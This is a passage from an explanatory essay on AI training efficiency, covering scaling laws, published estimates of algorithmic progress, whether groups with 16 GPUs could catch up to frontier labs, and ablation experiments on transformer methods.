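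The table applies the formula to models far outside the range Hoffmann's team trained. The standard error on E is 0.03, almost as large as the 0.038 gap between the data centre's predicted loss and the floor, so the table's last row is more useful as an illustration of the formula than as a prediction about any real model.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), the paper that made scaling laws famous, contains a real example of curves with different shapes. It compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as the transformers did, but fell behind on later ones because they could not make full use of a long context. Their disadvantage grew as the models got larger, so somebody who compared only tiny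 models would have underestimated the transformer.

However, Kaplan's charts plot loss against the number of parameters, so they don't show how much compute the transformer saved. Models with the same number of parameters can need different amounts of compute. For example, the same paper tested a recurrent transformer, which uses its parameters several times. It did slightly better than an ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters, but needed more compute per parameter.

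Most changes to a network's design have much smaller effects than changes to its scale. Kaplan's team found that a transformer with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. This led many researchers to think that scale mattered more than design, although the experiments varied only the proportions of one design.

A small group that suspects it has found a steeper slope must extrapolate unreliably from small runs to large ones. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four sets of training runs from earlier research and looked for curves that matched the data at least as well as the standard procedure's fit. When they extended these curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run, the estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of the spread came from poor fitting, and a more thorough search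 usually narrowed it. But in an artificial example where both curves were within 1% of the best possible fit, the estimates still differed by a factor of 75. With that much uncertainty, a real tenfold saving at large scale could easily go undetected, so somebody may have to pay for the large run to find out whether the saving exists.

### Why efficiency also helps large clusters

A more efficient method also works for developers with more chips. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, which applies to the largest budgets too.

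Pilz and colleagues imagine a company with a very large budget, a company with a moderate one, and an individual, all waiting for methods and hardware to become good enough for some new capability. The large company gets it first, then the second company, and finally the individual. By then, the large company has moved on to something better. This result assumes that everyone can use each improvement as soon as it appears and that budgets stay the same. In practice, they expect leaders to increase their spending faster and keep some of their best methods secret, both of which would widen their lead.

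The scaling law shows how large the performance effect could be. Suppose a new method reduced the compute needed to reach any given loss by a factor of 32,000. The group with 16 chips could then get within 0.038 of E, as close as the data centre gets now, and the data centre could get within 0.006. The company would still have the better model, but the gap in loss would shrink from about 0.2 to about 0.03. Whether the company has kept its lead depends on how much the remaining gap matters.

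Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that a lead in performance is sometimes worth very little. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and a better one is now of little use. When performance is that close to its ceiling, smaller groups catch up. But in areas such as financial trading, where a slightly faster program can take all the profit, the leader may keep winning with a very small advantage.

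### Whether small budgets catch up

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, put more weight on diminishing returns and conclude that small budgets will eventually come close to the leaders. They compare two developers who both start by spending $1,000 on training, which buys about 10²⁰ FLOP. One spends $1,000 every year. The other increases its spending about 3.6-fold each year. Both benefit from hardware that gives 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year and algorithms that make each FLOP worth 2.8 times as much. Effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year for the small developer and 14-fold for the leader. With the constants that Gundlach's team used, the difference in loss after t years is:

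gap = 0.85 × (3.9^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

The leader pulls ahead at first, and the gap peaks at 0.20 after a little over three years, then falls to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. By the tenth year the leader is spending about $340 million on a training run. By the twentieth it would have to spend more than $100 trillion, which is impossible. This doesn't undermine the conclusion, because the small developer would catch up sooner if the leader's spending slowed down. The timing is less certain, since the gap takes about ten years to peak with the flatter scaling curve from Kaplan's paper.

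Real data give the model only mixed support. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best model overall on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, with the best one that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens to use. The gap had narrowed considerably by 2025. When they compared models by size instead, as a rough substitute for training compute, the gap seemed to stay constant or grow. The second comparison is closer to the claim about small clusters, because that claim is about training a model rather than getting cheap access to a company's model.

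Some of the same researchers later showed that the result depends on how one measures capability. Fogelson and colleagues proved that if a score rises with compute but has an upper limit, the gap between the two developers must eventually shrink to zero. If the score has no limit, the gap usually remains or grows, and it disappears only when the score rises extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

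Suppose a task has many steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that makes a mistake on 1% of steps has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. A model that makes a mistake on 0.1% of steps has the same chance with a task of about 690. The two models differ by less than one percentage point in accuracy on a single step, but the second can finish tasks ten times as long. Fogelson's paper describes two software engineers who use such models. The one who checks the code every few hours will gradually stop caring which model wrote it, while the one who wants to leave the model alone for as long as possible will keep paying for the larger one.

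The two groups therefore disagree less than the title of Gundlach's paper suggests. Pilz's team accepts that leaders lose their advantage near a ceiling, and Gundlach's team accepts that competition could preserve it. Gundlach's team also limits its claim to models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text. They are unsure whether the claim holds for models that learn by trial and error or from self-generated data, because such models can keep learning things that human text does not contain. The methods Sutton favours are of this second kind.

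Another important assumption is that everyone shares the same algorithms. If the leader kept all its algorithmic progress secret and the small developer benefited only from cheaper hardware, the gap in Gundlach's model would peak at 0.55 after about six years and would still be 0.30 after twenty. Fogelson and colleagues point out that small developers still catch up eventually if some progress is shared, but that could take decades. Secrecy about methods could therefore matter more to a small group than the leader's spending.

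Both models assume steady progress in which the largest spender is always ahead. They describe how quickly others could follow a company that found a very efficient method, but barely cover the case where a small group finds one first and keeps it secret.

### Relative and absolute capability

A small group's model can be far behind the best one and still be dangerous. Capability relative to rivals determines who wins a contract or a game, but the danger in Byrnes's example of an engineered pandemic depends on absolute capability, meaning what a system can do regardless of how it compares with others.

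Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a model that can guide a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon. Most of the danger comes when a model can first do this, and further improvement may add much less. As efficiency rises, developers with small fixed budgets eventually reach the same threshold. Some specialised systems already need very little compute. Pilz and colleagues cite an early version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train. Sixteen H100s could do that much arithmetic in under five hours. Pilz and colleagues suggest that similar biological design tools could help someone develop a weapon.

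A stronger AI system protects against a weaker one only if its owners can use it for defence. In computer security, Pilz and colleagues think a leading company could use its better model to find and repair vulnerabilities before attackers exploit them with a weaker one. They are less hopeful about biology, since even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker one designed. Relative capability can also matter to an attacker. Fogelson's team notes that more compute may keep increasing the number of targets someone can attack or the speed of the attack.

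Both Gundlach's and Pilz's teams see the time before a capability spreads as an opportunity for governments, because regulators can watch the few companies that have it. This works less well if a new method suddenly and greatly reduces the compute needed for training. The EU's rules for the largest models use a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, 200 times what 16 H100s can do in 90 days. A small group with a sufficiently efficient method could build a dangerous system while staying far below that threshold.

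### Ideas or scale

By 2025 prominent researchers were again asking Sandberg's question of whether hardware or ideas were holding AI back. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the "age of scaling" had lasted from about 2020 to 2025. He thought the field was returning to an "age of research", this time with very large computers. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what the models could do, and said they still generalised much worse than people.

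Sutskever also argued that testing a new idea doesn't require the largest cluster. The researchers who invented the transformer in 2017 used no more than 64 GPUs for any experiment, which he compared to about two of today's GPUs. He has an incentive to believe this because his company has less computing power than its main rivals, but the history of the transformer supports his claim.

Lockwood (2026) bases his argument in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* on his experience running large AI training clusters at Microsoft. He has since moved to VAST, a company that sells data infrastructure. In his account, Microsoft spent billions on a supercomputer to train the successor to GPT-4, and the resulting model was disappointing. OpenAI released the model, GPT-4.5, in February 2025, charged about 15 times as much per token as for GPT-4o, and withdrew it within months. Meanwhile,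 OpenAI's first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, was a success. Lockwood infers from the release dates, and from the lack of any announcement of a second giant machine, that OpenAI trained the reasoning model on a smaller, older cluster.

That inference is indirect, and Lockwood describes his talk as partly fact, partly extrapolation and partly opinion. A disappointing model also doesn't show that the scaling law failed, though he claims it does. Under the formula above, ten times the compute reduces the loss above E by only a third, so a model can improve exactly as predicted and still not be worth its price. Reasoning gives companies another use for chips, because models generally do better when they use more compute on a problem, up to a point.

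Companies have continued to build large clusters. Microsoft's Fairwater design connects hundreds of thousands of GPUs, and Amazon built its Rainier cluster from nearly half a million of its own chips to train models for Anthropic. Lockwood mostly blames sunk costs. These sites take years to complete, and Microsoft bought the land for one in 2023, when GPT-4 had just made scale look like the way to improve models. Fogelson and colleagues suggest a simpler reason, that revenue has so far grown fast enough to justify the spending. A large cluster is also useful to a company that trains only moderately sized models because, as Lockwood himself explains, it can finish a month's training in a few days, so engineers find out sooner when a run has gone wrong.

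Even if Lockwood is right, a small group couldn't do what he describes. His example compares a cluster of 10,000 GPUs with one of 100,000. Sutskever's argument is more relevant to 16 chips, but it concerns finding an idea and showing that it works. In the same interview, he said more compute does help a company that wants to build the very best system, especially when its competitors all use the same approach.

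## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

The previous section's comparison of leaders and followers assumed that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 2.8 every year. Published estimates of this factor range from about 3 to about 60. A group with 16 chips would have to wait about seven years for methods good enough to reproduce one of the largest training runs of 2025 if the factor is 3, and about two years if it is 60.

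Researchers get these figures by picking a level of performance and working out how much less training compute later models needed to reach it. They need to know how much compute each model took, which companies often keep secret, and they need a test that stays informative for years, which few tests do.

### Compute for a fixed loss

The early measurements were of image recognition. *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a paper by the AI research organisation Epoch AI, describes how Hernandez and Brown rebuilt 15 open-source image classifiers in 2020. They found that matching AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012, now took 44 times less compute. The compute needed had halved every 16 months, falling by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

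For *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 and recorded how well each one predicted standard passages from Wikipedia and from an older collection called the Penn Treebank. They then fitted Hoffmann's scaling law, modified so that each parameter and each training token counts for a fixed percentage more every year. Training compute grows with parameters times tokens, so the two gains multiply. They found that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, which is a factor of 2.7 a year, usually rounded to 3.

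The paper gave a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months for the halving time, equivalent to 1.8× to 5.3× a year. Updated data widened the interval to between 1.5× and 64× a year, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a survey by one of the paper's authors. He also reports a criticism he calls potentially devastating, which is that the paper assumed every laboratory has equally good methods at any given date. Without that assumption, the growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

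### Compute for a fixed benchmark score

Loss on Wikipedia text says little about whether a model can write software or solve problems in physics. Benchmarks test such skills directly, but most of them become too easy within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. A model gets a capability score and a benchmark gets a difficulty score, and the gap between them predicts the result. GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 at 2.65. They then related capability to training compute:

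capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

This estimate treats capability as k × ln(compute) + b, where k is the gain from more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Models in one family use the same algorithms and data, so they have the same b, and comparing small models with large ones gives k. Across three families of Meta's Llama models, k averaged 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

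The estimate depends on k, which is based on twelve models. Using k from the Llama 2 family, the compute needed falls 4× a year. Using k from Llama 3.1, it falls 20×, and the full range is 1× to 50×. Estimating k from all the models at once lowers the result to about 3×, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so this approach attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute. A simple regression on compute and release date also has trouble separating the two, and gives 20×.

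Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which advocates international limits on AI training, used a more direct method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published in December 2025. He set thresholds at every fifth point on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, then an average of ten benchmarks. For each threshold, he listed the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model and drew a line through them. On the median line, the compute needed falls 16-fold a year. An average that gives more weight to the thresholds Scher trusted most gives a 57-fold annual fall.

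Most of these lines pass through only two to eight models, and their slopes range from 2× to 30,000× a year. A commenter thought this wide spread showed that the method was unreliable. Scher agreed that it ruled out confidence in any one number, but replied that most of the slopes were well above the 3× he had previously believed. After weighing the other literature, he settled on an estimate of 20×, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2× and 200×.

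As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B beat it with 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about an eleventh as much, which works out to a 47-fold fall per year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, so it costs more to use. Scher estimates that running it through the index cost about $38, roughly 11 times the $3.40 for the older model.

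The saving in training compute would be partly illusory if developers were only moving computation from training to use. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured the cost of use by multiplying the number of tokens each model needed to complete a benchmark by the price per token. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, they looked only at open-weight models and divided out the fall in hardware prices. Anyone can download and run open-weight models, so competition keeps their prices close to costs. The remaining fall was about 3-fold a year. Overall, models have become cheaper to use at a fixed score as well as cheaper to train.

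| Source | Period | What stays fixed | Yearly fall | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | Loss on standard texts | 3× | 1.5–64× with updated data |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly 2023–2025 | Capability across 38 benchmarks | 6× | 1–50× |
| Scher, 2025 | 2023–2025 | Score on one index | 16× or 57× | 2–200× around an overall guess of 20× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | 2024–2025 | Benchmark score, counting the cost of use | 3× | Prices fell 1.7× to 31×, faster for higher scores |
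| Epoch AI's survey | Earlier studies | Capability, counting all training compute | 10× | 2–50× |

Publications from 2026 mostly reuse these numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2× to 6×. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses 3× as a cautious choice but mentions the newer 6×. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites the whole range from 3× to 60×.

### Why the estimates disagree

Scher measures catch-up progress, which is how much the compute needed for a capability falls after somebody first reaches it. Progress at the frontier is harder to measure, because it depends on how much compute an old method would have needed to match today's best model. Nobody ran the old method at that size, so researchers must extrapolate from smaller models.

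The compute needed for a given capability can appear to fall very fast when the first model to reach that level used more than it needed. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in Scher's data to pass 45 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with far less estimated compute, but algorithms did not become ten times more efficient in that week. Similarly, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 a month after its release with about a fifth of the compute. If that fivefold drop were repeated every month, the yearly factor would be 5¹², or about 244 million. The commenter suspected that such models had produced Scher's whole result. Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, and the average fell from 57× to 44× while the median stayed at 16×. The commenter then withdrew the objection.

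Followers can also use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance for 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. Scher deliberately includes such savings because a group trying to catch up will use whatever models it can get. Ho's 2025 paper excludes models known to be distilled, but including them barely changes its estimate. A small group can benefit from distillation only if someone has already built a stronger model and lets others use it.

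Much of the rest may come from better data. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so at 10× a year DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient. Epoch's survey calls this hard to believe of two fairly similar designs. It argues that careful filtering, and text that developers generate to teach particular skills, explain a large part of the gain. A fixed-loss study largely misses this, because text that teaches a model to solve mathematics problems may not improve its predictions of Wikipedia text.

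Benchmarks have the opposite weakness, because developers can train for the test. Ho and colleagues checked for this by scoring models separately on benchmarks that AI companies advertise and on ones they don't. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the advertised benchmarks, which could be chance. With their average k, that difference would correspond to about a factor of two in training compute. This would inflate a comparison between two models, but it is far too small to turn 3× a year into 60×.

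The measured rate also depends on the threshold chosen. An old method can reach an easy score with a little more compute but might never reach a hard one, however much compute it uses. So the harder the test, the more of the improvement seems to come from algorithms. Scher's index includes tests of how well models use software tools, which hardly anyone trained them to do in 2023, so some of the early models in his data look less efficient than they were at the tasks of their time.

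For a small group that wants to repeat what others have done, catch-up progress is the right quantity, and 3× is probably too low. Even Scher's critic agreed, but considered 16× to 26× slightly high. The best-supported single number is perhaps Epoch's 10×, though its author says his estimate might change from day to day.

### Sixteen chips and Grok 4

Sixteen H100s running at 40% of peak speed perform about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, about 2,500 times as much. If the compute needed for Grok 4's abilities falls by a factor of r each year, it will take ln(2,500) ÷ ln(r) years to fall to what the 16 chips can perform in a year. The last column of the table is for a group that replaces its chips on a constant budget, where each dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute each year, the figure given in *From AGI to ASI*.

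| Yearly fall in required compute | Wait with the same 16 chips | Wait with newer chips for the same money |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 7.1 years | 5.2 years |
| 6× | 4.4 years | 3.6 years |
| 10× | 3.4 years | 2.9 years |
| 20× | 2.6 years | 2.3 years |
| 60× | 1.9 years | 1.7 years |

Training would then take another year. Meanwhile, the largest training runs are growing by about 5× a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. After 4.4 years at that rate, they would be over a thousand times larger than Grok 4's, so much stronger systems would exist by the time the group had a model equivalent to Grok 4.

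Starting from Grok 4 also lengthens the estimated wait, because the model was so inefficient. GPT-5 used a fifth of the compute, and starting from it shortens the wait at 6× a year from 4.4 years to 3.5. The gap is much smaller still on Scher's index. Grok 4 was the first model in his data to score above 65, and less than three months later DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is 19 times what the 16 chips can do in a year, a gap that would take 1.6 years to close at 6× a year. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 somebody would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, almost exactly what the 16 chips can do in a year. His 80% range ran from a tenth of that figure to ten times it, and his critic guessed 3 × 10²³. Scher expected the makeup of the index to change, so a fair check of his prediction has to use the 2025 version.

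Reasonable inputs can therefore lead to an estimate of either a few months or seven years, and the choice of target capability matters about as much as the rate at which the compute needed falls. A model that matches Grok 4 on ten benchmarks may still be worse at work those benchmarks don't cover.

The calculation also assumes that the group knows the methods, and that the methods cut compute by the same factor in small training runs as in large ones. Both assumptions are doubtful. Open-weight models seem to trail the best closed ones by a few months to a year, so the group may not know the newest methods. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, found that the largest past gains appeared only with a lot of compute, yet most of the estimates above assume the same saving at every scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists measurements at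 several scales among the data that researchers most need.

Finally, the catch-up trend measures how fast the compute needed for a capability falls after somebody first reaches it. Suppose a company trains the first AGI with 10²⁸ FLOP. If the compute needed then falls by a factor of 6 each year, 16 chips could repeat it in a year's training after about six years, or after two years and eight months if the factor is 60. We can't use the trend to predict when the company will train the first AGI, or whether a small group could do it first.

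### How long the fall could continue

A rate of progress that has held for ten years can still drop. The survey of other fields by Ho and colleagues gives an example from linear programming, a standard technique for planning and scheduling. Better algorithms made one leading program over 1,000 times faster between 1988 and 1995, or 2.7× a year, which is similar to the rate for language models today. From about 2001 to 2020, algorithms gave a further ninefold gain, or only 1.12× a year. These figures come from two studies that used different programs and problems, so the comparison is rough. Even so, the later rate is slower than the doubling every five years that *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) proposed as a sign that progress in AI had slowed.

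Some savings are available only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) mentions removing duplicated text from training data and Hoffmann's correction of the balance between model size and data. Ho's 2024 paper estimated that the correction reduced the compute needed for the largest models by a factor of 2 to 4, equivalent to about a year of ordinary progress. Everyone has now adopted it, so later savings have to come from other improvements.

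To measure how much harder progress becomes, Tadepalli estimates how many times efficiency doubles each time the total amount of research ever done doubles. The central estimate is 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). At 1.07, the 2,500-fold gain in the example would take about 1,500 times as much research as people have done so far. At 2.52 it would take 22 times as much, and at 0.45 more than 30 million times. These figures are only rough illustrations because Tadepalli's model concerns the compute for running AI researchers, though it takes its rates from the same literature on algorithmic efficiency. At any of these values, efficiency keeps improving at a constant yearly rate only if research effort keeps growing exponentially.

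AI systems might supply that effort. In a software feedback loop, AI improves AI algorithms and the better AI then improves them further, without new hardware. Progress keeps speeding up in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations and eventually slows down in nearly all the rest. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for more of this uncertainty than all the other inputs combined. Epoch's survey leans against an explosive loop, because much of the measured progress may well have come from running a few good ideas at ever larger scale. It still gives about a 15% chance that, once AI has automated AI research, efficiency rises 100,000-fold within a year.

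*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the research group Forethought, also puts the gap in learning efficiency between language models and humans at a factor of 100,000. At 3× a year, the gap would close in ten and a half years, and at 60× in under three. For the trend to continue after that, machines would have to learn more efficiently than people do, which nobody has shown to be impossible. But if human efficiency were the limit, training a human-level system on 16 chips would take six months using Byrnes's estimate of the brain's speed, and five years using Carlsmith's.

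### A new kind of method

Byrnes expects a method that reaches human level with about a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The yearly rates don't rule out such a saving arriving at once. It would take 20 months at 60× a year and more than six years at 3×, but these rates are averages over many changes to systems of one general kind, and the changes come in jumps. Pilz and colleagues note that progress in image recognition came from separate inventions rather than a smooth improvement. None of the inventions they list came close to a thousandfold saving, which is a reason to think such jumps are rare, but we can't tell from the record of one family of methods how good the best undiscovered one is.

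The trend doesn't support Byrnes either. Sixty-fold yearly reductions in compute from cleaner data and from copying stronger models aren't evidence that anyone is getting closer to the learning algorithm he has in mind. Once found, a new method would also improve at its own rate. For programs that learn video games and simulated movement by trial and error, the practice needed to reach a fixed result has halved every 5 to 18 months, depending on the task. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model*, an older forecasting tool, took its base rate from image recognition and adjusted it separately because progress towards transformative AI might be faster or slower.

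Barnett treats steady efficiency gains and a new kind of AI as separate ways for governments to lose control of AI training. If efficiency rises steadily, they can keep lowering the amount of compute above which a training run needs permission, until a single consumer graphics card is enough to train capable AI and the approach fails. Governments would get no such warning from a new kind of AI.

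## Experiments on which efficiency gains work at small scale

The waiting times in the previous section were based on the assumption that a better method saves the same fraction of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Researchers can't test this with data on released models, because companies rarely train the same model with and without a new method. Researchers instead use ablations, which are experiments that remove one part of a system to see how much worse it gets.

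In an ablation, researchers train two models that differ only in whether they use a given method, and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same loss. If the model without the method needs 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and the model with it needs 3 × 10¹⁸, the method has a compute-equivalent gain of 2. Repeating the comparison at several sizes shows whether the gain stays at 2, grows or shrinks. Researchers also have to tune each version separately, or a method can look bad only because the settings suited the other version.

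### Five methods at two sizes

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, call a method compute-independent if it helps about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent if it does little or even harm until there is plenty of compute. They count three methods as compute-independent:

- Layer normalisation keeps the numbers passing through a network in a steady range.
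- Rotary embeddings tell the model how far apart two tokens are.
- FlashAttention does the usual arithmetic in blocks that fit into a chip's fastest memory.

The compute-dependent group consists of the transformer itself and three changes to it. Mixture of experts splits part of the network into many sub-networks and uses only a few for each token. Sparse attention processes each token using only some of the earlier ones, and multi-query attention reduces the memory a model needs to generate text.

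They tested five of these methods on small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, training each for 50,000 steps. The gain is the number of steps the baseline took divided by the number the modified model needed to match the baseline's final loss.

| Method | Gain at 50 million | Gain at 110 million | Lowest loss at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.542 |
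| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 | 3.498 |
| Rotary embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 | 3.398 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 | 3.532 |
| These three together | 3.48 | 1.80 | 3.287 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 | 3.535 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 | 3.418 |

These results support the classification only weakly. The combined gain from the three compute-independent methods fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, though it should have stayed the same. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The runs also stopped after about a twelfth of the steps that the full-size model needs, so part of the gain may only be faster learning early in training.

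The last two rows are also inconsistent. At 110 million parameters, both methods ended with a lower loss than the baseline, so by the paper's definition their gains should be above 1. If the losses are right, sparse attention went from harmful to helpful between the two sizes, which would fit the classification better than the published gains do.

FlashAttention's gain is about 1 because it doesn't reduce the number of operations. However, it cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320, which would matter to a group with few chips.

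The experiments left out the two methods with the largest claimed gains. Sanderson and colleagues estimate a gain of 7 to 11 times for mixture of experts, based on published comparisons, and 20 to 50 times for the transformer, based on the translation results in the original 2017 paper. In that paper, a transformer trained with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP beat the best earlier English-to-German system, which had used 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Sixteen H100s can perform 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in about nine minutes. So even if the transformer is compute-dependent, a small cluster has far more compute than is needed to show a large gain from it.

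### Why multi-query attention does little for a small model

A transformer computes a query, a key and a value for every token. It compares the query with the keys of earlier tokens to determine how much of each earlier value to use. Many "heads" do this in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. When generating text, the model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens and reads them all from memory for each new token. Multi-query attention shares one set of keys and values across all heads, which shrinks this store by a factor equal to the number of heads.

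The smallest GPT-2, which is about the size of Sanderson's larger model, has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers. Its stored keys and values for 1,024 tokens take up about 38 megabytes. Sharing them across all the heads in a layer would reduce that to 3 megabytes, which makes little difference on a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Llama 3 70B has 64 heads in each of its 80 layers, and would need about 21.5 gigabytes per copy for 8,192 tokens if every head kept its own keys and values. Instead, groups of eight heads share them, which reduces the total to the 2.7 gigabytes given in the first section.

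Multi-query attention barely speeds up training at any model size, because in training the model processes all the tokens of a passage at once and doesn't have to reread the stored keys and values for each one. In the original 2019 experiments, training time per token fell only from 13.2 to 13.0 microseconds, while the time to generate a token fell from 46 to 3.8. The attention heads also lose some flexibility, so predictions get slightly worse. Multi-query attention therefore mostly helps people who run large models, and an ablation that measures training loss doesn't capture its main benefit, faster generation.

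### Where the 22,000-fold gain came from

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain the roughly 22,000-fold gain in language model efficiency between 2012 and 2023 implied by the estimates in Ho's 2024 paper. They began with ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. Normalising before each layer's main computation instead of after it improved efficiency by a factor of 1.87. The factor was 1.67 for a better optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters), 1.44 for rotary embeddings and 1.17 for a newer activation function. Changing the learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference.

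Multiplying such gains can overstate their combined effect. The separate gains from four changes since 2017 multiply to 3.55-fold, but together the changes gave only 1.33-fold. Including the switch from the older LSTM design, the product was 21.7 and the measured gain 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, which might run worse than the original Model T because the parts don't suit each other. In Sanderson's experiments, the combined gain from the three compute-independent methods nearly matched the product of their separate gains, so the size of the shortfall evidently depends on which methods researchers combine.

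Even including published estimates for mixture of experts (2x), better data (3x) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6x), the total gain was only about 76x. That leaves a factor of almost 300 unexplained.

Gundlach's team then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, from 1.6 million to 20–30 million parameters. The loss above the floor fell in proportion to C^−0.067 for LSTMs and C^−0.093 for transformers, where C is training compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. With these exponents, each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its compute advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4.

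The team extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. At that scale, switching from the LSTM to the transformer improves efficiency by a factor of 352. Hoffmann's correction of the balance between model size and data contributes another factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes 2.6, for a combined factor of about 3,360. The first two gains depend on scale, and they make up 88% of the total when measured in logarithms.

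This extrapolation is uncertain. If the difference between the two slopes were up to 25% smaller or larger, with the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Epoch AI objects in its survey that the curves extend about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning transformers than LSTMs, and better settings might improve the LSTM's slope. The evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is much stronger than the evidence for any estimate of how large it becomes.

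### What this means for small developers

If most of the gain depends on scale, developers who trained models of the same size every year gained much less than those with growing budgets. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which uses figures from the first version of Gundlach's paper, puts the efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 at 21,400-fold for developers who kept up with the growth in compute, but only 155-fold for those who stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months for the first group and every 13 months for the second. Nearly all of the second group's gain came from adopting the transformer, which was a one-time improvement.

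Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of perhaps 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than the 32-fold improvement Moore's law would give in ten years. Tadepalli combines four estimates of efficiency progress, one of which counts only the factor of 2.6 that doesn't depend on scale. That estimate comes to about 9% a year, much lower than the other three. If a small group could expect only 9% a year, the waits given in the previous section would be far too short.

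But these runs are much smaller than any a small cluster would do. Sixteen H100s perform 10¹⁶ FLOP in under two seconds and 1.3 × 10²² in about 24 days. On Gundlach's curves, a group with 16 chips could therefore now get nearly all of the 3,360-fold gain. The same is probably true of mixture of experts. Forethought cites two studies in which its gain grows with compute. The gain is 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in one study and 20-fold at 10²⁰ in the other. The estimates conflict, but 16 chips can reach either scale within three weeks.

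A small group would miss gains that appear only at scales between its own and a frontier data centre's, and none of these experiments comes close to that range. If a future method had the same advantage in slope over the transformer as the transformer has over the LSTM, a data centre with 32,000 times the compute of a small cluster would get a gain about 56 times larger than the cluster's. Fogelson and colleagues find that small developers come close to the leaders in the long run, and they say steeper slopes could delay this but would not prevent it.

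### Better data

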